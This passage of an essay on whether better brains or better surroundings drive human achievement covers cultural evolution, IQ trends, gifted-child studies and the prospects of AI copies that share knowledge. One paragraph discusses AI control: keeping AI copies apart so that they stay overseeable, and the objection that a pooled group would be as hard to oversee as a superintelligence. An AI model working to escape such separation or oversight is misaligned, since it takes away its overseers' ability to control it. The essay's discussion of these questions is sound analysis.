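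The table also lends some support to the view that better brains matter. In this model culture preserves skills, but how well it does so depends strongly on the learners' ability. Henrich himself says that the values of *a* and *b* depend on the learners as well as on the skill, though he assumes that all human groups learn equally well. If people became slightly better at learning, so that a skill of difficulty 8 became one of difficulty 7, the number of people needed to keep it would fall from 1,674 to 616. Reducing the loss in copying by an eighth would therefore help as much as multiplying the population by 2.7.

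Neanderthals' brains were about as large as ours, so Henrich suggests, more speculatively, that they may have had simpler tools than modern humans because they lived in smaller, less connected groups. Similar reasoning might help explain why technology changed so slowly for most of prehistory.

### Do larger groups have better tools?

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in 2010 on ten fishing and farming peoples of the Pacific. The sea separates island populations, which makes it easier to tell how many people were learning from one another. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that small island populations had fewer and simpler tools for catching seafood. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The fit is loose, though, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds, while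 Yap had about 4,800 people and 43 kinds.

The anthropologist Dwight Read argues in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that the data from Tasmania, the Arctic and the Pacific do not support Henrich's model. A rival explanation is that the complexity of tools depends on risk. In places like the Arctic, where a failed hunt can mean death, it is worth making an elaborate harpoon that rarely fails, but a stick is enough where food is easy to find. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools fit this explanation, and that Henrich's model works only if some people have implausibly high skill.

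Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the fullest attack in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman on the island. They also object that group size stops mattering in the model if learners copy only their parents or only what most people do. They add that a shrinking group need not give up a difficult skill. If its net-makers get worse and the daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90, people can practise more, trade, eat something else or accept 90 fish.

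They also dispute the facts about Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only tools Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept producing things that were harder to make, such as woven baskets, and knew many songs and dances. The two sides also disagree about the boats, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy canoes and Henrich calls crude rafts that women had to pull along while swimming.

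Finally, they counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one other cause, such as risk. Only two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population size mattered.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only some of the time, the process is slower, but the number of learners needed stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies the best person. They cite field studies in which children first learn from their parents and later improve by watching experts. Penan hunters in Borneo, for example, learned from outsiders to attract pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls, and one expert then taught the method to his son, nephews and several neighbours.

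They also argue that most of the negative studies should have counted everyone who shares knowledge, which may be thousands of people for a band of 300 that constantly meets other bands. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers seldom know how many people were in contact. Kline and Boyd's data are valuable for that reason, but they cover only ten islands.

Henrich and colleagues did not respond on Tasmania itself, saying that this would take a separate paper and that little depended on one example. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and the title of their *Reply to Henrich et al.* called the Tasmanian effect a red herring. But Krist Vaesen had shown four years earlier, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, that the model gives broadly similar results when its curve is replaced with an ordinary bell curve, though small groups are then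 somewhat safer.

Experiments disagree as well. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two to 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more difficult design, the net. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, from 2019, describes an experiment with paper planes, which flew further over successive generations when each new player could study one earlier player's work, but not when players could study two or four. The extra designs seem to have overloaded the players' working memory.

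More recent work looks at factors other than population size. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise how hunter-gatherers are organised. People move often between camps and live with many non-relatives, so knowledge can travel far beyond a small band. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, published in July 2026, considers how capable each individual is. It concludes that learning from others becomes established only among agents who know a moderate amount, because those who know too little give one another no cues worth copying and those who know a great deal hardly need to copy.

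Henrich's general claim seems sound. The Inughuit lost tools and regained them from visitors, and knowledge is easier to lose when few people hold it. But his main example, Tasmania, seems doubtful, and nobody has shown that group size is the main reason some societies have more complex tools than others.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Sceptics of superintelligence can cite Henrich's cases, in which capable people fail without inherited knowledge. But the same cases suggest that minds no cleverer than ours could achieve much more than we do if they passed on knowledge better. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* applies this argument to AI, saying that it is notoriously hard to train a student to the level of an outstanding expert, but easy to copy an expert program. The commenter also expects merging two minds to be far easier for AIs than for people, who have to explain things to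 each other in words.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds. They don't discuss Henrich's model, but the effect of each advantage in that model is easy to see.

| Advantage of digital minds | Effect in Henrich's model |
|---|---|
| Exact copying of program and memories | The loss in copying, *a*, falls to zero |
| Sharing of recorded experience | Learners can draw on everyone, not only on the best |
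| Faster input and output | Learners can study many more teachers |
| Faster thinking | Generations become shorter |
| Larger working memory | Harder skills become learnable |
| Ability to move between computers | Skills survive the loss of the machine that held them |

Larger working memory might also remove the problem that seems to have held back the paper-plane makers. Genewein and colleagues think it is plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually evolve much faster than ours, because humans have to compress what they know into speech or writing, and the next person has to reconstruct it.

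Exact copying produces nothing new by itself. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the formula gives a change of zero, so skill stays the same. Progress requires the copies to try different things. Suppose N copies all start from the best version so far and each tries one change, with results scattered like those of human learners at difficulty 7. If the best result is an improvement, every copy adopts it; otherwise, they all return to the version they started from.

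At that difficulty, a group of 300 people would lose 0.7 units of skill per generation. A group of 300 programs would keep its level and occasionally improve, because it can always return to an earlier version. A million programs would gain an average of 7.4 units per round, compared with 0.3 per generation for 800 people, and a round might take hours while a human generation takes decades. However, the gain grows slowly with numbers, as each thousandfold increase in programs adds only 6.9 units per round.

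A sceptic can answer that copies of one mind would tend to try the same things. Progress depends on the number of different attempts, so a million copies with only 100 different ideas between them would do no better than a group of 100, which is too small to make steady progress at difficulty 7. By this argument, human cultural evolution depends partly on people's differences and even on their mistakes. This fits Henrich's formula, in which a larger spread *b* speeds up progress.

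There is some evidence that today's AI systems lack variety. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river, and most of the rest as a weaver. That same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So even models from different companies can be less varied than you would expect from how many there are, perhaps because they learned from much the same human writing.

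But developers can create variety on purpose. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose many changes to a computer program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best while keeping a varied stock of others. It found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 tables of numbers in 48 multiplications, while the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. This is close to cultural evolution among copies, and it worked with only two language models. The process needs an automatic test to pick out the rare good idea, which exists for programs but not for, say, political strategy.

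Too much sharing can destroy variety. In a 2016 experiment by Derex and Boyd, groups of six people combined ingredients to find better remedies for an imaginary virus. When all the members of a group could see each other's work, they soon settled on the same approach. Groups that were only partly connected explored more approaches and did better. AI copies that pooled everything at once might also settle on one approach too soon, although their operators could easily keep some of them apart for a while.

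Merging involves a similar trade-off. Engineers can already combine neural networks by averaging their internal settings, and the result is sometimes better than any of the originals. This works well mainly when the networks began as copies of one network and have not drifted far apart. Genewein and colleagues likewise say that AIs can share raw learning signals if they are alike. So the AIs that could pool their knowledge most easily would often have the least to teach each other. More varied AIs would have to communicate through something like language, but they could still do it much faster than people.

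Fast communication may even have a drawback. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, general ideas because they can exchange so little information, and that a mind that could transmit everything would have less need to work out what matters. Genewein and colleagues discuss this argument and reply that AI trained on human data seems to pick up human abstractions, at least to some extent, but they leave open whether that is enough.

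Whether AI's advantage comes from pooling or from cleverer individuals also matters for control. In the comments on *How Smart Are Humans?*, Skalse argues that if the advantage comes from pooling, people could stop copies of an AI from interacting freely and still get useful work out of each one. Another commenter objects that a group of AIs collectively far smarter than any group of humans would be about as hard to oversee as a single superintelligence. Both could be right, since Skalse's proposal is to prevent such a group from forming. But keeping the copies apart would mean giving up much of what they could achieve together, which a company with competitors might be unwilling to do.

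## The same brain in different centuries

Chollet's gifted person of 10,000 years ago had few words, no writing and few hard problems, and could achieve far less than a gifted person today, though presumably with much the same brain. Yudkowsky describes a similar gap in his reply for MIRI. Someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses this example to suggest how baffling a superhuman mind's plans might be to us. But people in 1517 had brains like ours and lacked only the knowledge, so the example supports Chollet's argument at least as well.

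### The long wait for farming

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. According to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018), these people had brains of around 1,400 millilitres, within the range of people alive today. Farming began about 11,500 years ago and writing about 5,300 years ago, so our species spent 96% of its history without farming and 98% without writing.

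The British archaeologist Colin Renfrew called this kind of delay the "sapient paradox". He counted from a later date, when some people left Africa and began to settle the rest of the world, probably between 100,000 and 60,000 years ago. A baby from any part of the world can grow up to read, write programs or fly a plane, so the inborn ability to learn such things is probably older than the split between the people who left and those who stayed. Yet the descendants of both groups hunted and gathered for another 50,000 years or more, then went from the first farming villages to the internet in little more than 10,000.

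Climate probably explains part of the delay. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was dry and unstable and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well. The best evidence for this is that within several thousand years of the end of the ice age, people independently began to farm in south-west Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. The change in climate affected all of these populations. Many of them had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so it is very unlikely that each developed a better brain at about the same time.

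This is about the closest thing in prehistory to an experiment that changes people's surroundings but not their brains, and the result favours Chollet's view. For a long time, something in their surroundings does seem to have been the limiting factor.

Mild weather can't have been enough, though. The previous warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, lasted longer than the time since farming began, yet no farming is known from it. Perhaps there were too few people, or they had not yet built up enough knowledge about plants. *From Pleistocene to Holocene*, on the prehistory of south-west Asia, stresses rapid population growth and the emergence of large, permanent communities. Or perhaps people's brains in that earlier warm period were not quite like ours.

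### Did the brain stay the same?

Brain volume has certainly not grown since then. The table gives average volumes in millilitres from the collections of skull measurements in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Hervé, 2023).

| | *Human brains have shrunk* | Tattersall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 1,459 | 1,415 |
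| *Homo sapiens* before the end of the ice age | 1,458 | 1,499 |
| People in recent times | 1,304 | 1,330 |

Neanderthals had bigger brains than we do and died out about 40,000 years ago without farming. Much smaller brains were enough to make the first stone tools. Tattersall and colleagues report that the first toolmakers, more than 2.8 million years ago, belonged to species with brains of roughly 450 millilitres, not much above the chimpanzee average of 405. Making the tools took skills that no living ape has shown, but the toolmakers' brains did not grow noticeably afterwards.

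These cases are good evidence that brain size is a poor guide to achievement, but weaker evidence about brains in general, because a brain can improve without getting bigger. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, studied this possibility using scans of the inside of fossil skulls, which preserve the rough outline of the brain. The earliest *Homo sapiens* had long, low braincases. Today's rounder shape developed gradually, and only fossils younger than 35,000 years fully have it. As the shape changed, two parts of the brain bulged outwards: the cerebellum, which helps with movement, language and working memory, and the parietal areas, which are involved in planning, number and tool use.

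If the new shape reflects new wiring, the people of Jebel Irhoud did not have our brain, and that would explain much of the 300,000-year delay. But a braincase can change shape for reasons unrelated to thought. *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (2022) compared how the braincase develops from childhood to adulthood in living people and in 160,000-year-old fossils from Herto in Ethiopia. It attributes the unusual shape of the Herto adults' skulls to diet and way of life, not to a different brain. Even if Neubauer's team is right about the wiring, it would not explain the more than 20,000 years between the first fully modern braincases and the first farms.

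Chollet's example starts only 10,000 years ago, but ancient DNA suggests that genes affecting the brain have changed somewhat since then. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. In one test, they combined many gene variants associated with higher intelligence test scores today into a single genetic score. After correcting for migration and chance, they found that the average genetic score had risen by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years. They found no such trend for genes linked to brain volume.

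This is not a rise of 11 IQ points, because such genetic scores capture only a small part of the differences between people. Many of the same variants also reduce body fat and the risk of diabetes, which may be why they spread. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter. The rise also came too early to explain modern technology, since nearly all of it happened before about 2,000 years ago and it had stopped long before the steam engine, electricity and computers. Still, nobody can safely assume that the brain of 10,000 years ago was identical to ours.

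Earlier human brains may even have been larger than ours. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by the group, so the benefits of a big brain no longer outweighed the energy it used. They compared humans with ants, whose brains have grown in some social species and shrunk in others.

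Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the same data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (2022) and found no shrinkage. More than half of the 987 skulls were about 100 years old, and only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls from each century so that the recent ones could not dominate, and found that brain size was stable over 300,000 years. DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this method gives a single odd skull as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled century. They also cited decades of earlier studies from several continents that found brains had shrunk by about 100 to 150 millilitres.

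The date of 3,000 years ago looks uncertain because so few skulls date from around then. Brains seem more likely than not to have shrunk since the ice age, although bodies became smaller too. Either way, the change matters little for ability. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and others found a correlation of only about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ among living people. A loss of 150 millilitres is about one standard deviation, so even if the whole correlation were causal, the average person would have lost about 4 IQ points. Albert Einstein's brain, at about 1,291 millilitres, was slightly smaller than today's average.

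### A century of rising IQ scores

The past century allows a cleaner comparison, because it is too short for much evolution and psychologists tested people throughout. Scores on the same tests kept rising from one generation to the next, a pattern called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples covering almost four million people from 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, overall IQ scores rose by 0.28 points a year, or 28 points a century. Scores for solving unfamiliar problems rose fastest, by 0.41 points a year. Scores on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, rose by only 0.21 points a year.

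According to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that Americans in 1932 had an average IQ of 80 by the standards of the 1990s. Nearly a quarter of them would have counted as "deficient" by those standards.

Brains grew somewhat over this period, probably because of better food and health. In 2024 Charles DeCarli and colleagues reported that, in one long-running American study, people born in the 1970s had brains nearly 7% larger than people born in the 1930s. Given the correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, this would account for 2 or 3 IQ points, while scores rose by about 11 points in 40 years, so most of the rise must have another cause. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance* notes that gains in Europe were smaller during the Second World War, which is what we would expect if living conditions drive them.

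More recently the gains have slowed, and in several countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores have fallen. Some people suspected that the less intelligent were having more children, or that immigration had lowered the average. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested such explanations with the scores of more than 700,000 Norwegian men, most of whom took the test at 18 or 19 for military service. Scores rose among men born between 1962 and 1975, then fell among those born up to 1991. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers. Brothers inherit their genes from the same parents whichever year they are born, so a change in who has children can't explain the pattern. Something in the environment must have raised scores and later lowered them.

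Schooling is one likely cause of the earlier rise. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets with over 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, depending on the method.

| How the researchers isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Comparing adults who had the same test scores as children but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
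| Comparing people before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The cut-off comparison measures children while they are at school or soon afterwards, so some of the gain may fade later. The comparison based on law changes is probably the best guide to a lasting effect. At about 2 points per year of schooling, a country that added five years during the twentieth century would have gained about 10 of the 28 points.

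### What exactly improved

Neisser thought it was still controversial whether intelligence itself had risen. Flynn doubted that his grandparents' generation had been mentally disabled and looked for an explanation in habits of thought. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, an American in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that scores full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn also cited interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria did with peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. One man replied that he couldn't tell because he had never seen a German city. He could surely reason about camels he knew, but he was not used to reasoning from premises outside his experience.

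Statistical evidence supports the view that the gains are partly in particular skills. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share general ability. If only general ability had risen, two people with the same general ability, one tested in 1950 and one in 1990, should do equally well on average at each part of the test. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked five sets of scores and found that the later group did better on some parts than their general ability could explain. A 2015 study of about 1,100 Scots by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary similarly found that extra years of schooling went with better scores on some tests but not with higher general ability.

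This weakens the Flynn effect as support for Chollet's view. If modern surroundings have mainly given people habits that happen to help with IQ tests, intelligence in his later sense, skill-acquisition efficiency, may not have risen at all. But classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases are useful far beyond the tests, especially in science and programming. A society where most people have these habits can do more with the same brains, whether or not the improvement counts as intelligence.

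### How a small advantage grows

The Flynn effect once seemed to contradict research on twins. Suppose, as many such studies found for adults, that genes account for 75% of the variance in IQ. Surroundings then account for the other 25%, so a difference of one standard deviation in surroundings changes IQ by 7.5 points. But young Dutch men gained about 20 points on one test between 1952 and 1982. To produce that gain, surroundings would have had to improve by 2.7 standard deviations. The average young Dutchman of 1982 would have needed better surroundings than 99.6% of his predecessors in 1952, which is hard to believe.

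William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in 2001. A child whose genes make him slightly taller and quicker enjoys basketball more, so he plays more, gets onto the school team and receives coaching. His small inborn advantage leads him into surroundings that enlarge it. An identical twin raised elsewhere would probably go through something similar. A twin study therefore attributes the whole difference to genes, although practice and coaching produced much of it.

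A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can make surroundings powerful. Suppose that each year a person's surroundings add half of the lead the person had the year before. A child with a permanent inborn advantage of 5 points leads by 5 points at first, then by 7.5, then by 8.75, and eventually by close to 10. If the child instead gets 5 points from a good teacher who stays for a single year, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points the next year and 1.25 the year after. The gains from most programmes that raise children's scores fade in a similar way.

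People are also part of one another's surroundings. When more people play basketball well, everyone has to play better to keep up. Suppose this adds a quarter of any rise in the average to each person's score. A lasting change, such as more demanding jobs, that directly gives everybody 5 points then eventually raises the average by 20 points, because 5 plus three quarters of 20 is 20. So surroundings need to improve by far less than the twin studies seemed to imply.

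The model fits several findings, including that genes seem to matter more in adults, who choose their own surroundings, than in children. But researchers have no direct measure of how strongly ability affects people's surroundings, and they can make the model fit almost any rise by adjusting the value they assume.

The model explains how surroundings can matter so much, but it gives little support to the critique. It implies that a better brain tends to lead to better surroundings, so the total effect of a small improvement in the brain is larger than its direct effect. Chollet could fairly answer that a talented child finds a good team and a coach because they already exist. Nobody has built a school for a mind far beyond the human range, and such a mind might have to create its own.

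### Could a faster mind have got there sooner?

Over the centuries, people achieved vastly more with roughly the same brains, but this does not show that brains made no difference. Both formulas in the earlier two-input illustration predict a large rise when surroundings improve and the brain stays the same, and the historical record contains no better brain to compare with.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky asks whether, if surroundings are the bottleneck, technology will be no more advanced in 100 years than it is today. If it will be more advanced, people haven't yet taken every opportunity that today's surroundings offer. Chollet might answer that opportunities come in sequence, so each age can take only the next step. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't then "run through them much faster."

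The effect of faster thinking on progress depends on how much of the time is spent waiting, for example for crops to grow or furnaces to be built. If waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
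|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Yudkowsky's guess that AI researchers with brains 1,000 times faster would make progress about 50 times faster implies that waiting takes up about 2% of research time. Faster brains would make no difference only if waiting took up 100%. Chollet's position is more plausible if it means only that the share is high, which it may well be in farming or medicine.

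A better thinker may need fewer rounds of trial and error, so the waiting time is not entirely fixed. Wild wheat drops its seeds when ripe, while domesticated wheat holds them until the harvest. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated from field experiments that early farmers could have brought about this change in as little as 20 to 30 years by harvesting in the right way. Archaeological finds suggest that it took well over a thousand. The plants and seasons were the same in either case, so most of that time was not necessary. It is less clear whether a cleverer farmer would have worked out what to do. A sceptic can say that the farmers lacked knowledge of heredity rather than intelligence, but someone who thinks greater intelligence would have helped can reply that somebody has to think of the theory of heredity first.

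The world also has far more brains than it did 10,000 years ago. The population was perhaps 5 million then and is more than 8 billion now. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations produce more ideas, and showed that for most of history population grew faster the larger it already was. If so, part of the apparent effect of better surroundings comes from having over a thousand times as many people thinking. Better technology also feeds more people, so the effects of population and surroundings are difficult to separate. But because the number of brains and the amount of knowledge grew together, history is poor evidence that a lack of knowledge was the only limit.

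Chollet wrote in his essay that as knowledge grows, scientists need more years of training and work in narrower fields. This is a sign that brains may now be the limit in science. Yudkowsky answers that "Our brains don't scale to hold it all", and that every newborn has to start again from nothing. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones found the same pattern among American inventors, who were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Unlike a person 10,000 years ago, who had too little to learn, a scientist today has more worth learning than anyone can take in, so a mind that learned faster or remembered more would have plenty of use for those abilities.

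## People of exceptional ability

We can't compare today's human brains with better ones from the past, but living people differ a good deal in ability, and Chollet's 2017 essay uses those differences as evidence. He argued that if the brain determined what a person achieves, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world", but mostly they do neither.

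According to Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), Chollet accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to succeed in life than someone with an IQ of 70. But he saw no evidence that people with IQs of 170 have more impact in their fields than people with IQs of 130. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124. Chollet asked how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with IQs of 170 or more would solve a problem a tenth as important as Watson's.

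An IQ score is a rank. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and reset them as scores rise over the generations. On that scale, about one person in 650,000 should reach 170, or some 12,000 people worldwide. (Chollet's figure of 50,000 fits an older scale with a standard deviation of 16.) About 15,000 times as many people score above 130. So even if people above 170 were each 100 times as likely to make a great discovery as people between 130 and 170, they would make less than 1% of the great discoveries made by everyone above 130. We should therefore expect a list of great scientists to show moderately high IQs, whether or not higher ability keeps improving the chance of a great discovery.

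Feynman's score is also a poor measure of his ability. It came from a school test, and in 1939 he placed among the top five in the Putnam competition, the leading mathematics contest for American undergraduates.

*Richard Carrier on the Singularity* quotes a stronger version of the argument, in which even people "ten times smarter" than Carrier produce no more science or technology. But a rank can't show that one person is ten times smarter than another, because it gives only people's order and not the size of the gaps between them.

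### Terman's gifted Californians

Chollet cited a study that the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) describes how Terman's assistants searched California's schools. In grades three to eight, each teacher named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest child, and the brightest from the year before. These children took a group test, and those who did best took an individual IQ test, on which they usually needed 140 to join the study. Including high-school pupils and others, the study had 1,528 members, all from about the top 1%. Picking the youngest child in a class was a slightly better way to find such children than asking the teacher who was brightest.

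About 70% of the men and 67% of the women in the group finished college, roughly eight times the rate for Californians in general. In 1940, 45% of the employed men worked in the professions, compared with 5.7% of all employed men in the state. By their mid-thirties, they had produced about 90 books, 1,500 articles and more than 100 patents. A few of the men were policemen or firemen, and one drove a truck.

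Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* points out that none of the children in Terman's study became an unmistakable genius. Worse for the test, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had rejected as boys because they scored too low, later won Nobel Prizes in physics, while nobody in the study won one.

Terman's group of 1,528 people was too small for us to learn much from its lack of Nobel Prize winners. His search covered about 250,000 schoolchildren, and the two he rejected who later won make a rate of one in 125,000. If the children he selected had been 20 times as likely to win, the expected number of winners among them would still have been only 0.24, and the chance of getting none nearly 80%. The two rejections do show that one childhood test can miss extraordinary ability.

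Several of the study's other flaws make IQ look more important than it was. Nearly a third of the children's fathers were professionals and another half were in business or similar work, so many of the children would probably have done well with ordinary scores. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued in the 1950s that they had done no better than a random group from similar families would have. Terman also wrote them letters of recommendation and put in a word for them with Stanford's admissions office. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* describes how his interventions undermined his data.

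To find what separated success from failure within the group, Terman and Oden had three judges rate 730 of the men on how far they had used their ability, then compared the top 150 with the bottom 150, who had similar test scores. In the top group 90% had graduated from college, against 37% in the bottom group, but this difference is partly circular because the judges had seen the men's records. Two other differences are more informative. More than three times as many men in the top group had fathers with degrees, and wives and parents rated the men in that group far higher on perseverance and self-confidence. Terman and Oden concluded that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated".

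The women provide the book's best support for Chollet. The three highest IQs Terman's team ever found belonged to girls. Yet in 1940, 42% of the women were housewives without paid work, and only two of the group's patents had gone to a woman. The opportunities open to American women at the time explain a lot of this, and nothing in the scores does.

### The top 1 in 10,000

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is a better test of whether ability stops mattering above some threshold. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study of more than 6,000 participants in five groups.

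Stanley gave 12-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. Very able and extraordinarily able children both get nearly everything right on a test for their own age, but the SAT was hard enough to separate them. A child who scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, or 630 on the verbal part, before turning 13 was in about the top 1 in 10,000.

Vanderbilt University (2014) gives results for the children who met that standard in the early 1980s. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) followed 259 equally able children whom Duke University had identified separately. The figures for the top 1 in 100 come from earlier groups in Stanley's study.

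| Group | Doctorates (including law and medicine) | Publications and patents |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | About 25% by their early thirties | 7,572 articles and 681 patents among 1,650 people, by about age 50 |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Stanley's study | 44% by age 38 | 392 articles in science and technology among about 320 people |
| Top 1 in 10,000, Duke | 37% by age 40 | 9% held a patent |

Only a few per cent of Americans hold any of these doctorates. The share is much higher in the top 1 in 100 and higher again in the top 1 in 10,000, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce. The Duke result makes it less likely that the 44% figure was a fluke.

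The last column can't be used to compare the groups, because the top 1 in 100 had about 12 more years to publish, and the count for Stanley's ablest group covers only science and technology, although some of that group qualified through verbal ability. A 2008 study by Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow gives a cleaner comparison for publications and patents. They followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and compared only those with the same level of degree. Among people with doctorates, those with higher SAT scores at 12 or 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The same was true among people whose highest degree was a master's or a bachelor's.

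Comparing people with the same degree removes only some of the differences in their surroundings. The highest scorers may have had more ambitious parents or gone to better universities. Lubinski and Benbow (2006) say in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that the project developed ways to help such children learn as well as studying them, so some of their achievements may be due to that help.

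Still, Chollet's statement that there is no evidence of any benefit above an IQ of 130 seems wrong. The top 1% begins at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156, and people higher in that range did better on average. Hardly anything is known about differences above it, because so few people score that high. The project's leaders don't think that ability is sufficient either. Medical Xpress (2007) quotes them as writing that scientific expertise takes "much more than exceptional abilities".

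### Ramanujan and von Neumann

Srinivasa Ramanujan, born in southern India in 1887, had more talent and worse surroundings than almost any other mathematician. At about 15 he found a book by George Carr, a Cambridge tutor, that listed several thousand theorems, mostly with little or no proof. Ramanujan worked through them and began to discover his own. He neglected everything else, lost his college scholarship and became a clerk in Madras.

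In January 1913 Ramanujan sent about 120 results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy knew some of them already and could prove others with effort, but he had no idea how to prove a few of them. He decided they had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914, and he and Hardy found a remarkably accurate formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. The number 4 can be written in five ways, and 200 in almost four trillion. Ramanujan died in 1920, aged 32.

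Ramanujan's case strongly supports Chollet's view that surroundings can hold a brain back. Hardy later estimated that about two thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery. Some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were wrong because he had never learned the branch of mathematics that would have shown him the errors. He might not have started without Carr's book, and few people would have heard of him without Hardy. But Carr wrote the book for ordinary students preparing for Cambridge examinations, and they did not produce what Ramanujan did, even though many of them had better teachers than he ever had.

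Crivello makes a similar point about Einstein, who worked out special relativity as a patent clerk when many professors had more time, better libraries and cleverer people to talk to. This comes close to testing whether a better brain achieves more in the same or worse surroundings, which could settle the dispute. But the evidence is weaker because thousands of other clerks had theories too, and we picked Einstein knowing that his had succeeded.

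John von Neumann shows how far human ability extends. Born in Budapest in 1903, he put quantum mechanics on a firm mathematical basis, helped found game theory, worked on the design of the atomic bomb and described the layout that most computers still use. His ability impressed even colleagues who were among the best physicists alive. Enrico Fermi told a younger physicist that von Neumann was as much faster at thinking than Fermi as Fermi was than the younger man. Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's might point to a species superior to man.

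Chollet wrote that exceptional people do not solve problems others thought unsolvable. Scott Aaronson replied that von Neumann, Newton and Einstein did. These are fair counterexamples, but they don't show how much of the three men's success came from their brains rather than their circumstances. Von Neumann, for example, was a banker's son with private tutors.

### How narrow the human range is

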